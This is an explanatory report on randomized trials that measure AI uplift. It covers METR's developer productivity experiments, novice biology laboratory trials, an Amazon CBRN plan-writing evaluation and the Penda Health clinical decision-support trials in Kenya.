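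Each developer listed real tasks on their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and they mostly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, submitted the finished code for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked, including on changes the reviewer requested.

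These conditions gave the trial much higher ecological validity than the earlier trial in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), where programmers all wrote the same simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with an AI assistant finished 56 percent faster. But AI models' training data probably includes many such servers, and writing one did not require five years' knowledge of a project.

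METR's developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The estimand was the percentage change in working time:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The estimate was +19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +2 to +39. In the raw averages the difference was 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had predicted that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

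log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the task allowed AI use and 0 if not. The estimate of β was about 0.174, and e^0.174 − 1 is 0.19.

Since developers could ignore the AI, the trial measured the effect of having access to it. In the recordings that METR labelled, developers used no AI in about one in six where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden. Both made the two conditions more alike, as leakage did in the 2022 weather trial, so they are more likely to have hidden part of the slowdown than to have caused it.

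### What developers believed

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Using the tools for weeks barely changed the developers' opinion of them. A survey's estimate of the effect would therefore have been 39 percentage points from the measured value and in the wrong direction.

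The developers were better at judging which tasks AI would help with most than at estimating how much time it would save. AI did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they had predicted the largest savings. On the other tasks, the slowdown was greater where they had predicted smaller savings. Their predictions were like those of a weather forecaster who ranks days correctly by chance of rain but gives probabilities that are all too high.

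The screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found some evidence that the AI did poorly on such large projects and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. They warn that these explanations are speculative, because the trial was too small to compare many subgroups.

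Reading and rejecting a bad suggestion takes time, so a low acceptance rate does not necessarily show healthy scepticism. The developers could have avoided the slowdown by not using the AI on tasks where it did not help. They over-relied on the tool by consulting it too often, and a count of accepted errors would not include this.

The programmers may also have valued AI for reasons other than speed. Some said working with it took less effort, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the study.

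The trial had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it could not test for complementarity. In preliminary evaluations, AI agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the projects required.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

METR could have given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight. Randomising each developer's tasks is more precise because some people work much faster than others. Suppose developer A takes 60 minutes for a typical task and developer B takes 120, and AI makes both 20 percent slower.

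| Assignment | Average with AI | Average without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always uses AI, B never does | 72 minutes | 120 minutes | −40% |
| B always uses AI, A never does | 144 minutes | 60 minutes | +140% |
| Both use AI for half their tasks | 108 minutes | 90 minutes | +20% |

These differences tend to balance out in larger groups, but METR had only 16 developers. The developers also chose tasks of differing difficulty, and the regression accounted for much of this by including predicted times. With those predictions included, knowing which developer had done a task added little.

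Giving each developer more tasks does not increase the number of developers in the sample. Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider interval when they allowed for the fact that they could have recruited different developers. Because the main interval starts at only +2 percent, the evidence that AI would slow down other developers like these is weaker than the evidence that it slowed down these 16.

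Randomising tasks also has a drawback, because developers may get better at using AI during the trial, and the average then mixes results from beginners and experienced users. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. However, leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer completed did not change the result much. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work faster with AI, but a second developer later reported over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks brought the estimated speedup for the two to about zero.

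What a developer learns on one task may also carry over to the next. If AI explains an unfamiliar part of the code on Monday, the developer will work faster in that code on Tuesday without AI, and the trial will underestimate the AI's benefit.

Developers also chose which tasks to submit. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects, which were hard to describe as neat tasks, even though AI might have helped more with them. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the developers' work.

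Finally, people may do different work when they have AI. Developers in METR's study wrote 47 percent more code relative to the predicted length of the task when AI was allowed, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra code may have been useful work that the study measured only as added time. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, so extra work probably does not explain the slowdown.

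### The second experiment

The 2025 result is about the tools available in February and March of that year, when developers did most of the tasks. The participant who described holding back tasks also warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. AI has improved greatly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

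The second experiment used the same basic design, with more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Developers could now use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| | First experiment | Second experiment, returning developers | Second experiment, new developers |
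|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes a speedup. But if the two estimates are independent, the fall from +19 to −18 percent is about 2.3 standard errors on the regression's log scale, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Better tools probably account for much of the change, though the returning developers were a self-selected part of the original group and worked on different tasks.

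### Which way the selection biases the estimate

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks they chose. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

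Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 95 minutes and four would take 50, a saving of 23 percent overall. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven tasks is 11 percent. The trial would estimate that 11 percent correctly, but the figure is about half the saving across all the developer's work.

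Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is more serious because it undermines the comparison even for the submitted tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks without AI but complete them with it, the tasks finished without AI are easier, and AI looks slower than it is.

Both problems therefore make AI look less helpful, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. This argument assumes that developers avoid working without AI on the tasks where it helps most. Their wish to keep AI does not show this, since most developers in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. Better evidence is that those developers could tell which tasks AI would help with more, even though they overestimated how much time it would save.

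The size of the bias is unknown. METR cut the pay to a third, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to fill in the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of about 20 percent. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a high figure, so this is a test of how much selection might matter, not a best estimate.

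Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent and then works on something else may not know how many minutes to count for each task. The developer could finish twice as much in a day even if neither task took less time.

### METR's revised designs

METR listed several alternatives, including shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to the AI or no-AI condition. Assigning developers would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but it would be less precise and might make recruitment even harder, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

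METR has since piloted a design in which everyone uses AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

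Participants did not have to give up AI and could not choose an easier task. But the quantity being measured changed from the benefit of having AI to the benefit of having a newer model. The result also comes from a single task with a score that participants could keep improving, and much of a programmer's work has no such score.

Researchers can also study people's ordinary use of AI without assigning tasks. METR's *Notes* describes using 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on their productivity gains. Such transcripts show realistic work, but not how long it would have taken without AI. They also include jobs that people would never have bothered to do by hand, so adding up the estimated time savings can exaggerate the benefit.

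### Independent studies

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three independent field experiments on older AI assistants by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with AI, and less experienced developers gained more. This need not conflict with METR's first result, because Cui and colleagues studied a much broader group of developers and counted pieces of submitted code, which can increase if people divide the same work into smaller pieces.

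Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined that problem with records from 718 companies up to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI at different times, without random assignment, and assumed that the companies' output would have followed similar trends without AI. After companies adopted agents, their developers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more changes for review. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, which held up the extra code.

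METR's measure of working time would exclude most of this delay, because it counted the developer's own work after review but not the reviewer's time or the days spent waiting. A tool can therefore speed up each programmer without speeding up the team as much.

A sudden loss of access to a model can also serve as an experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about the two and a half weeks in June 2026 when a US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable. Developers who had to go back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, got almost as many changes accepted into their projects as before. If the article is accurate, a better model can be much faster on a fixed task, as in METR's pilot, yet make little difference to a team's output over a few weeks.

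### When "without AI" is no longer normal

In early 2025, programming without AI was still ordinary. By METR's second experiment, one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR could still forbid AI in the control condition, but that condition no longer resembled how many participants usually worked.

People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, a saving of 20 percent. If the programmer gets out of practice and the task later takes 125 minutes without AI but still 80 with it, the saving rises to 36 percent although the AI has not improved. Researchers running a trial would attribute the whole difference to AI, and could not tell from the results whether the tool had improved or the programmer had lost skill.

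*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a task would take an unaided person and timing only the person with AI. This removes the need to recruit a control group, but any error in the estimate directly affects the result. If experts estimate 80 hours and the true figure is 40, the calculated speedup will be twice the real one. Such estimates will also become harder to check as fewer people do the work unaided.

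An organisation that already uses AI and is considering a newer model does not need a control group without AI, because it can compare the new model with the current one, just as a weather service compares a new tool with its existing guidance. But METR also wants to know how much AI as a whole is speeding up AI research, which comparisons between successive models do not measure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR instead examined confidential evidence inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions.

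Weather services can still avoid this difficulty with a tool they have not released, because forecasters working without it are doing their normal job. Once forecasters depend on the tool, taking it away tests how well they would cope if it failed. That is worth knowing before an outage, but it does not measure how much the tool improved their forecasts when they first adopted it.

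## Novices in a biology laboratory with and without AI

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore experts on written tests of laboratory biology, which raised the concern that they could help unskilled people do dangerous work. Two studies have since put novices in a real laboratory and compared those who could use AI with those who had only the internet. In the larger study, with 153 novices, AI did not significantly raise the share who completed the main tasks, though those with AI tended to get further. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

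### Uplift as a measure of risk

Uplift gives a weather service a reason to install a tool, but it gives an AI developer worried about misuse a reason to add safeguards or delay a release. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that these two senses of "uplift" cause confusion and recommends describing the comparison instead.

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, many leading AI companies have committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, including chemical and biological ones. Governments and outside experts need the results to judge whether the companies are too cautious or not cautious enough.

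These studies are meant to show what a hypothetical misuser could do, but their participants are consenting volunteers doing harmless work. The studies therefore depend on construct validity, which here means that success on a harmless proxy task has to indicate whether someone could do a dangerous one. Weather testbeds mostly avoid this problem because their forecasters do their own jobs.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

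*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The procedure took about three days, and everyone could try twice. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

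| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but chance could easily explain its lead. If AI had no effect, random assignment would give the AI group a lead at least this large about 26 percent of the time for the first attempt and half the time for the confirmed protein. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with the wording of a prompt, so the results do not show what beginners could do without expert help.

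By watching preparatory sessions, the researchers found that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

They rejected a single yes-or-no test of uplift, partly because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. Instead, they would divide the task into segments, let everyone attempt every segment even after failing an earlier one, and record the mistakes.

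A test that gives only a yes or no provides little guidance on what to do next. Knowing that beginners depend on AI to operate unfamiliar equipment, for example, suggests a specific safeguard. This is a better reason to give up on yes-or-no tests than variation between people, which random assignment deals with if the groups are large enough.

The researchers also recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because AI cannot improve results much when most people already succeed. The risk is that almost nobody will finish it with AI either.

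### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, though four of them later admitted to using AI occasionally.

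Together, the five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, whereas the raters in the 2021 and 2022 weather trials could probably tell.

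Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

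The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. Participants could try to produce a virus only after they had grown cells successfully, so some of the AI group's lead in virus production may come from its advantage in growing cells.

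Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The results for these steps depend on one another, because someone who gets stuck early is missing from every later step. A statistical model based on how far each person got avoids this problem. It estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

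### Why the null result does not rule out uplift

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio divides one group's success rate by the other's:

Risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

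The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed at least 250 people per group, more than three times as many as it had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

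Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval makes a very large effect unlikely but is consistent with both a substantial benefit and a modest harm.

The result still contradicted what most experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts were 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. The trial is strong evidence against the 27 percent figure, since four successes among the 77 novices with AI are compatible with a true rate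 of about 2 to 13 percent. But it does not refute the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate, because the forecast ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio.

The forecasters' median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3 percent before the results to 0.2 percent afterwards. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, they raised it to 0.7 percent. Making novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory would roughly double the forecasters' initial estimate of the risk, which also depends on many things the trial did not measure.

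### Written tests and hands-on work

AI helps novices far more when the task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. But the AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so these teams often lacked complementarity.

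A common explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse.

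Bad advice is another explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's AI transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt.

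Twelve of the 56 people in the AI group completed the DNA task, or 21 percent. Among the 29 who had the right materials, the rate was 41 percent, so hands-on skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. But those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse even with the right materials. Trials should score the materials people use rather than the ones they request, because a request for everything on the list will always include the right ones.

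The proxy tasks also differ from real misuse. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and separated the work into distinct tasks, which made success easier. It also limited people to eight weeks and barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, which made success harder. A co-author of the trial acknowledges in a post for METR (2026) that nobody knows whether it overestimates or underestimates uplift outside the laboratory.

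### Training and safeguards

An uplift trial measures the model together with people's ability to use it. All of Active Site's participants had four hours of general training in AI use before random assignment, yet 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

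Participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that better use of AI would not help, because struggling people tend to ask more questions. A stronger test would randomly give some participants much longer training.

Safeguards also affect what a trial measures. If a model refuses to answer and the trial finds no uplift, the model may be unable to help, or its safeguards may have stopped it from helping. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so its trial measured how much the models could help someone who got past the filters. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6 percent of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. A developer needs to test models with and without safeguards, because a safeguard that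 works at release may fail later.

### A trial that informed a release

Unlike the Los Alamos researchers, Amazon needed a yes-or-no answer about a model it was preparing to release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

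Some participants wrote a plan with the model, some wrote one with only the internet, and some wrote one with the internet and revised it with the model on a second day. Amazon decided in advance to call uplift "material" if the model raised at least one of the grades by a tenth of the scale or more, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans.

The radiological plans showed material uplift, but the biological ones did not. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

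Requiring uplift in both comparisons reduces false alarms, but a model could greatly improve new plans and still pass if it showed no uplift in the revision comparison. In a safety test, missing real uplift is usually the worse error. "No material uplift" is therefore a much weaker finding than "no uplift". The revision comparison can also overstate uplift, because no group revised its plans without the model and some of the improvement may come from a second day of work.

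### Models that change before the results appear

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Four new leading models appeared during the trial, and participants received two of them partway through. The trial therefore estimated the effect of a changing set of models that was already out of date when the results were published.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and answer poorly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, although novices may still act incorrectly on better answers. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted a median success rate of only 7 percent with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026.

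METR's post proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but adding another model to a trial costs little once participants are in place. The plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do for a model whose weights anyone can download. The post also calls for trials with teams of experts, whom AI might help in ways that a study of novices would not show.

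Developers have meanwhile made their tests of AI alone more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the images in published papers may leave out the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out by itself. Such tests take much less time than a human trial, but they leave out the mistakes a novice would make.

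### What a report should include

STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy it if the developer describes the study fully. Its first version focuses on benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on human trials, but most of its items apply to both.

| STREAM asks for | Why it matters in a laboratory trial |
|---|---|
| The threat the test represents | Readers can judge whether the proxy task is suitable |
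| Results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability | Nobody can move the limit after seeing the data |
| Exact model versions and active safeguards | A refusal may look like a lack of ability |
| Who the human comparison group were, and how they performed | Uplift depends on what people can do without AI |
| Measures of uncertainty | Readers can see which effects a null result leaves open |
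| Time allowed for interpreting results before release | A rushed review may miss errors |

Some details could help a malicious reader. STREAM recommends leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

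## Clinicians and AI advice: trials in working clinics

Unlike the novices in the biology trials, clinicians make decisions that affect other people's health, so a trial can measure patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' performance. In 2025, clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, made fewer errors when an AI tool checked their notes, according to doctors who reviewed the notes. A later randomised trial found no significant improvement in patients' health within two weeks, but its results did not rule out a worthwhile improvement. Neither study measured how well clinicians work without the tool after months of using it, and most trials of AI advice do not measure such changes in behaviour.

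### From stored cases to monitoring

Medicine has a rough order for testing an AI tool. Patients are exposed to the tool's advice only from the third stage.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored cases | Whether the tool's answers are right | Whether it copes with live, incomplete records |
| Silent trial | How often it would be right, and how often it would interrupt | Whether clinicians would act on its advice |
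| Small supervised use | Practical problems and obvious harms | Rare harms and the size of any benefit |
| Randomised trial | The effect on decisions or patients | Effects that take longer than the trial |
| Monitoring | Rare harms and later faults | What would have happened without the tool |

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a test that Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran on stored cases. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from the hospital's emergency department. In one of these, it correctly suggested lupus as the cause of the patient's symptoms. But doctors had already treated these patients, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the model's diagnoses.

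In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases and researchers record its output without showing it to clinicians, so bad advice cannot harm anyone at this stage. NOAA's readiness levels follow a similar order, but none of them requires a randomised trial.

### The tool at Penda Health

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult to catch these officers' mistakes. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer asked for it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. An audit this small could miss a problem that occurs in 3 percent of cases, or about 30 cases a day at Penda's clinics. Officers used this version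 in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

In the second version, from January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically reviews the record whenever an officer finishes an entry on the patient's history, tests, diagnosis or medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can keep the original decision.

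The timing of the check mattered as much as its content. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, so the developers made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

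From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and ran it silently for the other half. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 officers without it. (The total is 39,579, although the paper's summary gives 39,849.) Officers used the first month to learn the tool, and the main results come from visits after 1 March.

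### Errors with and without the tool

A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. They did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avert one error. The approximate error rates in the table are based on these two figures. For diagnosis, averting one error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. That drop is 16 percent of the original rate, so the original rate was about 35 percent.

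| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The reductions in history, diagnosis and treatment errors remained significant after Korom and colleagues accounted for each officer seeing many patients. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one.

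A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. An officer who asked about a symptom but did not write down the answer would appear to have made an error. AI Consult also checks the notes, so it may improve record-keeping more than care. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where incomplete notes matter most. But officers with the tool also made fewer incorrect diagnoses and prescribed the wrong medication less often, which is harder to explain by better record-keeping.

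OpenAI had an interest in a good result. It sells the model that AI Consult uses, and it funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Several authors worked at OpenAI, which presents the project as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them. Hiding the groups from the raters limited OpenAI's influence on the ratings, but not on the choice of outcomes or the analysis.

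OpenAI's models also rated the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the doctors' ratings. The doctors' figure is safer to use because AI Consult also runs on an OpenAI model, and the two models may judge notes by similar standards.

### Getting officers to act on alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the tool's last response on at least one part of the visit was still a red alert. Penda could measure this in both groups because the tool also ran in the control group, without showing officers its alerts. At first the share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so officers who saw the alerts acted little differently from those who did not.

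Penda's staff then watched officers at work and found that the tool was often too slow. It slowed down as more officers used it at once, which a silent trial at full volume might have revealed earlier. The developers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, respected colleagues coached officers, and managers showed each officer with the tool how they ranked on alerts left in red. The share of alerts left in red fell to 20 percent among these officers and stayed at about 40 percent in the control group.

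The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent in the first month and 13 percent in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout for much of this improvement. But the software had also become faster and officers more experienced, and no group had the tool without the coaching. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Ranking officers by the alerts they leave gives them a reason to clear alerts even when the tool is wrong. For diagnosis, the ranking may be worth that risk, because raters found errors in 46 percent of visits left in red and 21 percent of those left in green. For tests, the figures were 29 and 31 percent, so pressing officers to clear red alerts about tests may have achieved little.

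The tool's design helps measure reliance, because officers enter a decision before the tool comments on it. However, this first decision becomes less independent of the tool over time. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, so they had learned to anticipate its objections.

### Whether patients did better

In the first study, 3.8 percent of patients whose officers had the tool said eight days later that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. The difference was not significant, and fewer than two in five patients answered.

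*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a more reliable test of the effect on patients, in which researchers followed up nearly all of them. Nature Medicine published the paper on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Doctors judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

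| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower (95 percent interval, 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The split between the AI and control groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group's patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

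The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a halving of failures from 2 to 1 percent. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, and say any true benefit is probably modest. But five fewer would cut failures by about a quarter, and the tool costs only four cents a patient to run. The trial therefore does not settle whether the tool has a benefit that a clinic would want.

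Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had sent the infant home, the child might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would not have counted a failure.

The trial does support the earlier finding about the quality of decisions. Doctors reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

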